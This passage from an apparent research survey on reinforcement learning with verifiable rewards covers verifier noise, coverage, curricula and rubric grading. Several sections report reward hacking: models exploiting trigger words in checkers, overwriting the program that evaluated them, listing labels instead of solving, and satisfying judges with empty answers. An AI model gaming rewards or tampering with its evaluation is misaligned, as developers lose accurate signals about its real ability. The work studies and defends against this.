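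These small losses are uncertain. With 20% of groups reversed, the 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and the validation set had only 90 problems. The current version of this work claims no general threshold, though other papers cite an earlier version for a tolerance of 15%. The noise also didn't affect the penalty for badly formatted answers, so part of the improvement may be in formatting.

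Whole-group errors are unusually easy to average out. If a correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73, it has −1.73 when the group is reversed. With 30% of groups reversed, its average advantage is 0.7 × 1.73 − 0.3 × 1.73, or +0.69, so training still favors it on average. Errors in individual rollouts also distort the comparisons within a group. At 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 with whole-group errors and 0.863 with errors in individual rollouts. J was 0.8 in both cases, so it doesn't fully determine how much even random errors lower the score, though the 0.863 figure comes from only two runs.

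A real model-based verifier did more damage. Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, the policy finished at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, while the score from the verifier kept rising. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of passing results, so false positives are a likelier cause than false negatives, but each verifier was tested in only one run.

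In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language-model judge as the reward for training four small models. Each model's average score on mathematics tests was higher with the checker. Training Llama-3.2-3B with the judge lowered its average from 12.6% to 8.7%. Random errors with a positive J should slow learning, not reverse it, so the judge's errors were probably not random.

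### What happens when the tests are leaky?

The errors of a real test suite differ from artificial noise because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of such errors in a preregistered experiment. One group of runs used the three original MBPP tests per problem as the reward, and the other used about 105 additional tests per problem instead. Everything else was the same, including the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the 250 training problems and the 400 steps.

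Before training, 15.3% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the additional ones. (The false-positive rate in J is a different quantity, the share of wrong programs that pass.) During training, the runs with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the runs with the stricter tests. On held-out problems, the runs with the stricter tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points behind to 0.74 ahead, so the original tests inflated the training score without a measurable effect on ability.

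Zhang decided beforehand that a loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable, and the result met this criterion. But training raised held-out accuracy by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on MBPP and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, so a loss of 1.5 points would have been most of the gain. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a loss of many points than against the loss of a large share of the gain.

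The training runs also showed no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow detectably. On the problem with the most persistent leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of error. Two other model families gave similar results. But all the models had 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and a larger model, or one trained for longer, might exploit the tests more.

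Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives and found that 47.6% were incorrect programs. The rest usually had another cause, such as a faulty additional test or a time limit.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi argue that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it depends on some other feature, such as a word or a format. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

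Egashira and colleagues added false positives to a checker for arithmetic tasks, so that it accepted some wrong answers. Without these errors, the trained model answered 85.6% of problems correctly. When the word "python" triggered a false positive, accuracy ended at 0.6%. When opening with "Certainly" triggered one, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Random errors mostly delayed learning.

Measuring J before training can miss such an error completely. If 1% of wrong answers contain the trigger word, the false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99. As the policy uses the word more, the false-positive rate rises towards 100% and J falls towards zero, even though the verifier is unchanged.

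The policy moves in this direction because using the trigger yields a higher average reward than trying to solve the problem. If honest attempts succeed 60% of the time, their average reward is 0.6, while a response with the trigger always receives 1. Once every response contains the trigger, all the rewards in a group are equal and nothing moves the policy back towards correct answers. If the trigger worked only half the time, using it without attempting the problem would yield an average reward of 0.5, less than an honest attempt. Egashira and colleagues found that models did not exploit a trigger of this kind.

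In their experiments, the damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned, multiplied by how often the model used it at the start of training. This gives researchers some ability to predict which errors are exploitable, which they might otherwise learn only by watching models exploit them.

Exploitable errors also occur in real verifiers. One logic task asked models to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but its checker tested only whether the labels were right. Trained models learned to list the labels without finding the rule, and one did so on up to 74% of the hard problems. In another experiment, a model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It cheated in 99.9% of rollouts, and its true success rate fell to 1.2%. Some LLM judges accept responses that contain no answer.

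The leaky MBPP tests were systematic too, but each loophole belonged to a particular problem, so the policy probably had no single trick that worked across many of them. Models also differ in the exploits they discover. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B largely resisted cheating even after training on examples of it, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

False negatives can also change behaviour. When a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

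### Is imperfect good enough, or is noise destructive?

Gupta and Joshi point out that two 2026 papers with seemingly contradictory titles study different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues, whose title calls an imperfect verifier good enough, reversed results at random. Zhu and Kang, whose title calls noisy data destructive, replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, so each error rewarded the same mistake every time. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, the average loss on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

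Random noise has also produced conflicting results. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and to 75.9% with clean rewards. When half were reversed, it failed to learn, as the theory predicts for a J of zero. In another study, random noise caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, so the theory's prediction of full recovery did not apply. It also left out GRPO's usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring it recovered about 6 points.

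This reconciliation is plausible, but it does not explain why Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although J was still 0.4. Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of results across studies, because the models and budgets differ too much to compare their size. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Some figures in the review, including those for Plesner and colleagues, differ from those in the current versions of the papers.

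### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that if developers' only information about correctness is the verifier's verdicts, they can't in general find its exploitable errors by studying the training run more closely. They prove this for a verifier that doesn't change and never rejects a correct answer.

With the same verifier, prompts and starting policy, training produces the same responses, rewards and updates whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases.

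Developers may know that some accepted answers are wrong, but they can't tell from the record which ones. They also can't use the record to design a correction that is certain to make wrong accepted answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer. Any correction based on the record would do harm if the correct and wrong accepted answers were swapped, and the record would look the same in that case. A KL penalty has the same limitation because it uses no information about which answers are correct.

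The theorem is a worst-case result. It no longer applies if a developer reads some responses and notices that a program just prints the expected output, because that information did not come from the verifier. However, the theorem does mean that better logging of the same verdicts can't replace an independent check.

Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace a string of digits according to given rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so copying the hint would pass. After GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this outcome likely by first training the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples used the shortcut. In a simpler simulation, training improved correctness when 10% of accepted responses were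 wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

### Does verifier error set a floor?

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, a position paper from Alibaba, propose a general limit. They compare the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier with the true distribution and assume that the KL divergence between them is at most ε. If the reward always lies between −C and C, then

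|measured reward − true reward| ≤ C√(2ε)

For example, if a verifier accepts 60% of a policy's answers but only 50% are correct, the divergence between these rates is about 0.02 nats. The formula therefore limits the gap to 0.20, while the actual gap is 0.10.

The formula limits only the difference between the measured reward and the true reward, so it doesn't support Ding and Wang's argument that the verifier's error limits what further training against it can achieve. For example, the rule-based checker with 10.4% false negatives would give a perfect policy a score of 89.6%, and the 10.4-point gap would remain even though the policy had nothing left to learn.

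The assumption of a fixed ε is also hard to satisfy. The divergence can grow as the policy changes, and in the digit experiment it would have reached about 3.8 nats. For rewards between 0 and 1, the formula rules nothing out once ε reaches 0.5. If developers calculate ε for each response separately, it becomes infinite whenever the verifier accepts an answer that is certainly wrong. The formula can describe how misleading a measured score is, but it doesn't set a lower bound on the trained policy's errors.

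### Corrections and what they have to work against

If developers know a verifier's error rates, they can correct for random errors directly. The backward correction of Cai and colleagues replaces each reward with

(reward − FPR) / J

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J (one minus both error rates) is 0.7. Subtracting the false positive rate from the checker's 0-or-1 reward and dividing by J gives an accepted answer 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Correct answers then receive 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. However, dividing by a small J magnifies the noise in the reward.

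The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. In the same example, it gives accepted answers a weight of +0.2 and rejected answers −0.8. The weights average zero for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so on average training pushes only against wrong answers. Both corrections have to bypass GRPO's normalisation, which would turn the corrected rewards back into the original advantages.

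Cai and colleagues tested both the backward and forward corrections with artificial errors that depended partly on the answer's format. Training without a correction lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%. The gains were smaller with the errors of a real rule-based checker. In that test, the researchers used a small language model to recheck a sample of rejected answers and estimate the false-negative rate. Training with the forward correction then produced scores 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than training with the checker alone.

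The table compares these corrections with others. The figures come from Gupta and Joshi's review, except for the results of Cai and colleagues and of Moya and colleagues.

| Correction | Errors in the test | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward and forward corrections | Random, format-dependent and real rule-checker errors | Higher scores than uncorrected training | The forward version failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes |
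| Small model rechecks rejected answers | False negatives from a rule checker | 2.6 to 2.8 points, for 6% more time per step | The study doesn't report the small model's false positives |
| Repairing the 18 leakiest test suites | False positives from MBPP tests | About half of the false positives removed | Finds only the leaks that the audit samples |
| Stricter logic checker | Listing labels without finding the rule | Training score stayed close to the true score | Works for one kind of task |
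| Trusted verifier on some training steps | Trigger words | Prevented collapse when used every second step | The policy kept using the trigger |
| Auditing accepted answers | Copying a misleading hint | 95.2% correct with a quarter of accepted answers audited | One small model on an artificial task |

A more accurate verifier doesn't always improve training much. One verifier classified answers far more accurately than a standard mathematics checker, but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Gupta and Joshi found seven studies that tested defences against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no method shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together.

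## Can a reward teach a model something its base model cannot do?

Training with pass-or-fail rewards mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. It has also enabled models to solve some problems that they failed on every one of hundreds or thousands of tries before the training. The largest such gains came when researchers also trained the model on simpler steps or gave it worked solutions.

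### How rarely a hard problem produces a signal

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries. A group of 64 rollouts then contains a success with probability 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%. The rest of the time all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Training on the same problem repeatedly raises the chance of seeing a success. If the model solves the problem about once in 10,000 tries, 100 passes with 64 rollouts each have a 47% chance of producing at least one success. But if it solves the problem only once in 10 million tries, the same 6,400 rollouts have a 0.06% chance.

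Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of producing any finite text. In practice, "cannot do" means "succeeds too rarely for anyone to have seen it". If a model fails all n attempts, its true success rate is probably below 3/n, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.02% for 16,384.

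### The coverage principle

Chen and colleagues write their measure of poor coverage as

Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N, for y drawn from π

Here π is the good policy and π̂ is the pretrained model. If the good policy writes a particular proof 1% of the time and the pretrained model writes it once in 100,000 tries, the ratio π/π̂ is 1,000, and the proof counts as uncovered for any N up to 1,000. Best-of-N sampling with about N samples provably falls short of the good policy's success rate by an amount roughly proportional to Cov_N.

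The coverage principle is the further claim that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage of whatever the training text covers. The usual measure of pretraining, cross-entropy (how badly the model predicts the next token on average), doesn't explain why. A standard argument from it gives the number of samples needed as roughly

N ≈ exp(KL / ε)

where KL is the divergence between the text's distribution and the model's over whole responses, and ε is the shortfall one will accept. With a KL of 1 nat and an ε of 0.1, N is about 22,000. But the divergence tends to grow with the length of the response. Doubling the length could raise N to 485 million.

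Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can improve without this dependence on length. KL is an average, so a few badly predicted responses can make it very large, whereas coverage only counts how many responses lie beyond the threshold. For example, if a 1-in-1,000 event never appears in the training data, a simple model may give it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but only one outcome in 1,000 is uncovered.

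On a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and coverage predicted pass@N at large N better than KL divergence did. So a base model that predicts text better is not always a better starting point for post-training.

The theory assumes the training text contains good responses to the task reasonably often. Developers also can't compute coverage directly because it depends on the unknown distribution that produced the text.

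### Do trained models solve more problems, or the same ones more often?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with the models they started from, using up to about 1,000 samples per problem. In mathematics, the starting models were the 2024 base models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Other groups had trained the RLVR versions, mostly with GRPO and a reward for correct answers only. In programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already had some post-training. Both models in each pair received the same prompts, without worked examples.

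The trained models scored higher with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them, usually between tens and hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. Even trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead eventually fell behind. The pattern was similar in programming and visual reasoning.

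A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem 10% of the time and the other 2%. After training, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 6% to 45%, but its pass@k can never exceed 50%, and the base model overtakes it at k = 14. Yue and colleagues found this kind of polarisation in real models, where training increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and also the number at zero.

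They also tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on the same data. The choice of algorithm made little difference, as each trained model's pass@1 was about 43 or 44 points below the base model's pass@256. None came close to reliably solving in one attempt every problem the base model could solve at least once in 256. Sampling 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty is meant to keep a model near its starting point.

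Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains all the reasoning paths of the trained one. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two AIME problems. Their pass@k curves are stronger evidence, although they come from an early stage of this kind of training.

A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's solutions scored higher than its base model at every k. Network size was therefore not the obstacle, since the network could learn to solve more problems when its training data included another model's reasoning.

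### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues went further, drawing up to 16,384 samples per question and recording which questions each model solved at least once instead of comparing averages. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts and adjust for how many questions each model could have gained or lost.

| Trained model | Questions gained | Questions lost | Gained, as a share of those unsolved before | Lost, as a share of those solved before |
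|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 36 | 163 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 48 | 175 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 | 56 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 | 86 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 | 23 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 | 23 | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 83 | 104 | 12.2% | 12.0% |

The main finding is that every model lost more questions than it gained. But the starting models had already solved most of the questions, so they had many more to lose than to gain. In five of the seven rows, training gained a larger share of the unsolved questions than it lost of the solved ones. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, since two rounds of sampling from the same model would not solve exactly the same questions. Chance could easily explain a difference as small as 16 gained against 23 lost,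 but not one as large as 48 against 175.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On one hard graph-colouring task, training raised the success rate with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both the starting model and ProRL reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, training raised the one-attempt rate from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. On three other tasks, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

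Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset, once to imitate written solutions and once by reinforcement learning with DAPO. On Minerva, reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but imitation did better with 256 attempts (66.9% to 55.2%). Imitation maintained or increased coverage on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. The written solutions gave the model information that a pass-or-fail reward can't supply.

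### What does one success in 1,000 tries mean?

At large k, guessing alone can produce a high pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,000 of 63%. A verifier that accepts one wrong answer in 1,000 would also give a pass@1,000 of 63% to a model that can't solve the problem.

Guessing repeatedly helps a model more if its wrong answers vary, because giving the same wrong answer 1,000 times is in effect making one guess. Reinforcement learning makes wrong answers vary less. Wu and colleagues found that a measure of the spread of final answers fell after training in every comparison they made. For ProRL, it halved from 1.30 to 0.66, while average accuracy on mathematics rose from 54.5% to 65.4%.

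Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the 2024 AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one unclear case, and 4 of 6 for the trained model. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where correct answers are hard to guess, so guessing probably doesn't explain the crossing at a few hundred samples. The hand checks cover too few problems to settle what happens at several thousand samples.

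If a model produces a sound solution only once in 1,000 tries, a user needs a reliable verifier to pick it out from the 999 wrong answers. For a user without one, training that raises the rate to 50% provides an ability the model didn't usefully have before, whatever its pass@1,000 was.

In training, a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 tries still produces at least one success in about 6% of groups of 64 attempts, and reinforcement learning can reinforce those successes. Pass@k at large k is therefore a better measure of what training could reinforce than of what a model can do in use.

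### Longer training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) tested whether earlier runs had stopped too soon. The researchers started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They used GRPO with a KL penalty and periodically replaced the frozen reference model with the current policy.

The ideal solution in the first section shows why these resets could matter. With a reward of 1 for success and a β of 0.2, the best policy multiplies the odds of success by about 148, so a success rate of 1 in 10,000 can rise to only 1.5%. If developers then reset the reference and train again, the odds can rise by another factor of 148, which brings the success rate to 69%. Real training would still have to find the first successes by sampling.

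The results in the table are therefore mixed evidence for longer training. ProRL's second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it failed on many more that the starting model had solved. Four members of the ProRL team also worked on *The Invisible Leash?*, so the two projects do not come from entirely opposing groups.

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that coverage first shrinks and may later expand. They study logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. For a token v with probability π(v) and advantage A(v), and a learning rate of η, the expected change in its logit is

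η × π(v) × [(1 − π(v)) × A(v) − Σ π(u) × A(u)]

where the sum runs over all the other tokens. If the advantages average zero under the policy, this simplifies to η × π(v) × A(v). A token's logit therefore changes in proportion to how often the model chooses it as well as how good it is.

Suppose a solution can begin in three ways. The table leaves out η and uses the success rate minus the average as the advantage.

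| First step | Success rate after it | Probability early on | Change in logit | Probability later | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60% | 59% | +0.116 | 98% | +0.002 |
| Poor | 10% | 40% | −0.121 | 1% | −0.005 |
| Rare | 90% | 1% | +0.005 | 1% | +0.003 |

Early on, the usual step's logit rises 23 times as fast as the rare step's, although the rare step is better. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the rare step's probability falls slightly. Once the usual step dominates, it is barely better than average, and the rare step's probability begins to rise. The later changes are much smaller, which would explain why expansion takes so long.

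The derivation covers single-token responses and leaves out the KL penalty and the limit on each update. Expansion also requires the rare step to remain likely enough after the first stage for the system to sample it. Yao and colleagues suggest learning only from rollouts with negative advantages, which makes failures less likely without making the usual solution even more likely. They report that this preserves most of the base model's diversity and achieves competitive accuracy.

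Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model over 300 steps of training with DAPO and saw no late recovery. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two harder sets, coverage rose slightly partway through training but ended below its starting value. However, 300 steps may have been too few to reach the second stage.

### Combining simple skills

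Training on easy tasks can make hard ones solvable. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem 17% of the time, about 70 times as often.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four invented systems of calculation, chosen so that the models could not have memorised the answers. In one, a model adds movements along a line whose lengths are written in a letter code for base-7 numbers. The researchers gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma models 100 training steps on 12,800 single-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps.

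Before training, a model failed some test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it could solve 22.6% of them at least 12.5% of the time, and its average success rate on those newly solvable problems was about 60%. Success rates on whole problems also correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Whether these abilities are new depends partly on how many attempts the base model is given. A model with a 0.24% success rate has a 73% chance of failing all of 128 attempts, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024. The same improvement could count as a new ability for Wang and colleagues and as a preserved one for Wu and colleagues. The improvement is large in practice by either definition, and it came from a sparse reward on well-chosen tasks.

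Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single steps they had already mastered, though this mostly didn't happen with the Qwen models. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the objective, which maximises average reward and doesn't protect any particular skill.

### Curricula with a little help from a teacher

In June 2026, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, described a method that targets problems at the edge of a model's reach. Each round has three stages:

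- The researchers sample each training problem up to 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs.
- A stronger model writes solutions to 20 problems, 10 that the current model rarely solves and 10 just beyond its reach, and the current model learns to imitate them.
- GRPO then trains on a range of problems that includes enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

Three rounds of the curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by 9.8 points across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had left a combined 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts at each, and the curriculum made 226 of these solvable. Since 350 problems were unsolved at the end, about 38 that the starting models had solved must have become unsolved. Gains therefore outnumbered losses by about six to one, whereas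 Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains.

Part of the gain is due to the teacher's solutions, which brought in outside information. Imitation alone widened coverage in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. The main comparison has no run with the teacher's solutions but without reinforcement learning, so it can't separate the effects of the two. But the teacher supplied only twenty solutions per round, and these plausibly mainly produced the first successes for GRPO to reinforce.

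Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 both started at 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, far below what such models usually achieve. A short length limit or an unfamiliar answer format may have lowered these scores, in which case some of the gain came from fixing that problem. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

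### Partial credit on one AIME problem

Clay and colleagues argue that these limits come from sparse rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. Their evidence includes the AIME problem from the first section, where a sparse reward raised the success rate from 3.9% to 10.2% and a dense reward raised it from 3.9% to 92.2%.

The 32-billion-parameter judge checked each rollout for five milestones from the known solution, such as setting up a factorisation and noticing that both branches of the solution include the point (0, 0). The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so a rollout with all five but a wrong answer earned 0.6. A correct answer earned 1, and the answer 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice, also earned 0.6.

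This is good evidence that partial credit can greatly speed up learning, but weaker evidence that it creates abilities the base model lacked. Before training, the model solved the problem in 5 of 128 attempts (3.9%). At that rate, a group of 64 rollouts would contain at least one success 92% of the time, and a group of eight would contain one 27% of the time. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, the model could already solve the problem. However, Clay and colleagues report that some of the trained model's solutions combined partial steps in new ways.

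The version of the model first trained away from the correct answer is a better test of whether partial credit can overcome a missing ability. With the dense reward, it stayed at 0% accuracy, although its average reward climbed to about 0.6. A rollout earns 0.6 for reaching every milestone, or for answering 118, without getting the right answer. The model had probably relearned the reasoning but not the final number. If every rollout in a group earns 0.6, partial credit no longer provides a training signal either.

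The film-quotation task shows the same limit. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and it stayed at 0% even with a dense reward, which gave partial credit for coming close. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that started at 0.3% reached only 7% with the dense reward. Partial credit works when some attempts come closer than others and the model can improve on the closer ones.

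### Process reward models in practice

A process reward model is meant to provide this kind of credit for thousands of problems, usually without a list of milestones for each. It can also give a correct answer a lower score if the reasoning is faulty. Clay and colleagues note that earlier work with these models has had mixed results.

One difficulty with process reward models is that their errors accumulate over steps. If a model wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and its errors are independent, it accepts every step of a correct ten-step solution only 60% of the time, and of a correct 30-step solution only 21% of the time. It is therefore most likely to misjudge long solutions, which most need partial credit. Averaging the step scores reduces this problem, but a solution with one fatal error can then score nearly as well as a correct one.

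Besides penalising loops, Clay and colleagues guarded against three other ways in which a policy can exploit partial credit:

- It can stop after a few easy steps if these earn a comfortable score, so later milestones were worth more.
- It can write promising reasoning without committing to an answer, so a missing final answer cost 0.5.
- It can satisfy the judge with a wrong solution, so an exact check of the final answer overrode the judge whenever the answer was correct.

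The last safeguard is only partial, because the judge still decides the score of most wrong answers. As with any learned reward, a policy trained with a learned process reward model may also find phrases or layouts that raise a step's score without improving the step, and longer solutions give it more opportunities to do so. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive to collect credit without solving the problem, but it has no effect under ordinary GRPO.

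These difficulties, along with the cost of labelling steps, help explain why DeepSeek and others used final-answer checks instead. Partial credit is easier to give when the task has built-in milestones, as when a program passes some of its tests.

### Is the limit in the reward, the base model or the tasks?

If a model gets each of a problem's four steps right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 tries, so a reward for the final answer almost never provides a signal. A reward for the first step would provide one immediately, because about six of 64 rollouts get that step right. If training raised every step to 90%, the model would solve the whole problem 66% of the time. In this case the reward limits the gains from training, because the base model can already do each step some of the time.

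A better choice of tasks could remove the same limit. Developers could make each step a separate problem with a pass-or-fail reward, as Wang and colleagues did. Either way, someone has to know the steps and how to check them. If nobody does, developers can still add easier problems that use the same skills and hope the skills carry over to the harder ones.

The loss of coverage comes mostly from the training objective, of which the reward is one part. Maximizing average reward does little to preserve rare successes. Raising the success rate on one problem from 60% to 90% offsets the complete loss of 30 problems that the model solves 1% of the time. A pass-or-fail reward also gives no extra credit for finding a second way to solve a problem.

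The base model sets the limit when it almost never gets a necessary step right. If it gets one of the four steps right once in a million tries, rewarding that step or setting it as a separate task still produces almost no successes. Developers then need a better base model, or solutions written by a person or a stronger model, unless they can break the step into parts the model sometimes gets right.

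## What happens when no answer can be checked automatically?

When no program can check an answer, developers have a language model grade it, usually against a reference answer or a written list of criteria. Training on these grades has improved models' medical advice and fiction. It fails when the model being trained learns to produce responses that the grading model overrates. In some runs, those responses contained no answer.

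### Why a program can't mark an essay

A verifier requires either one right answer or a test that every right answer passes, and an essay has neither. Many different essays on the same question can be good, and a reader weighs evidence, structure and style together. Medical advice contains some checkable facts, such as a dose, but its quality also depends on which warnings it includes and what it omits, and the patient's recovery comes too late to serve as a reward. Nobody knows whether a research plan was good until someone has carried it out, which may take months.

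Human grading doesn't solve the problem either. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite work in which even experts agreed only moderately about the quality of creative writing. The paper also cites an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended tasks such as writing, advice and explanation, so the problem affects much of what people want from these models.

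### From a bare score to a rubric

The simplest substitute for a verifier is to show a language model the prompt and the response and ask for a score from 1 to 10. Pan and colleagues note that language models used as judges tend to favour their own outputs, and that the order in which they see two responses affects their choice.

The judge can compare a response with a reference answer, as in the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 recipes. This works well for short answers that people can phrase in many ways, but probably less well for essays, because a good essay may share little with the reference.

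A rubric splits quality into separate criteria, which the judge marks as met or not met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Language models wrote the criteria for each prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which a response met by avoiding a mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

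One prompt is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly could cause harm. The table applies a simplified version of the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A gives the full 780 and includes the calculation. Answer B gives 150 with an explanation, but leaves out the calculation.

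| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Recommends about 150 | 1.0 | not met | met |
| Explains why to correct only partly | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Shows the arithmetic | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met | not met |
| Avoids the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | met |
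| Weight earned, out of 5.3 | | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Reward | | 0.51 | 0.49 |

Answer A, which recommends the unsafe dose, scores higher. Raising the pitfall's weight to 2 would reverse the order, but answer A would still earn 0.42 and could beat other weak answers. A disqualifying criterion that gives 0 to any answer recommending the full dose works better here, because answer A would score 0 and answer B would keep its 0.49. However, the judge's errors on that criterion would then matter more, since one wrong verdict can reduce the reward for an otherwise excellent answer to 0.

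Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. With this method, the judge decides how to weigh the rubric's criteria, and it gave the best results overall.

### What rubric training has gained

"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric method achieved a relative gain of up to 31% over training on a single overall score from the judge, given without a rubric. GPT-4o mini also graded this test, so part of the gain may come from learning what that judge rewards. The relative gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, so the judge's preferences hardly affect the score.

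A smaller experiment helps to show where the gain came from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Bare score from a judge | 23.9% |
| Judge's score against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
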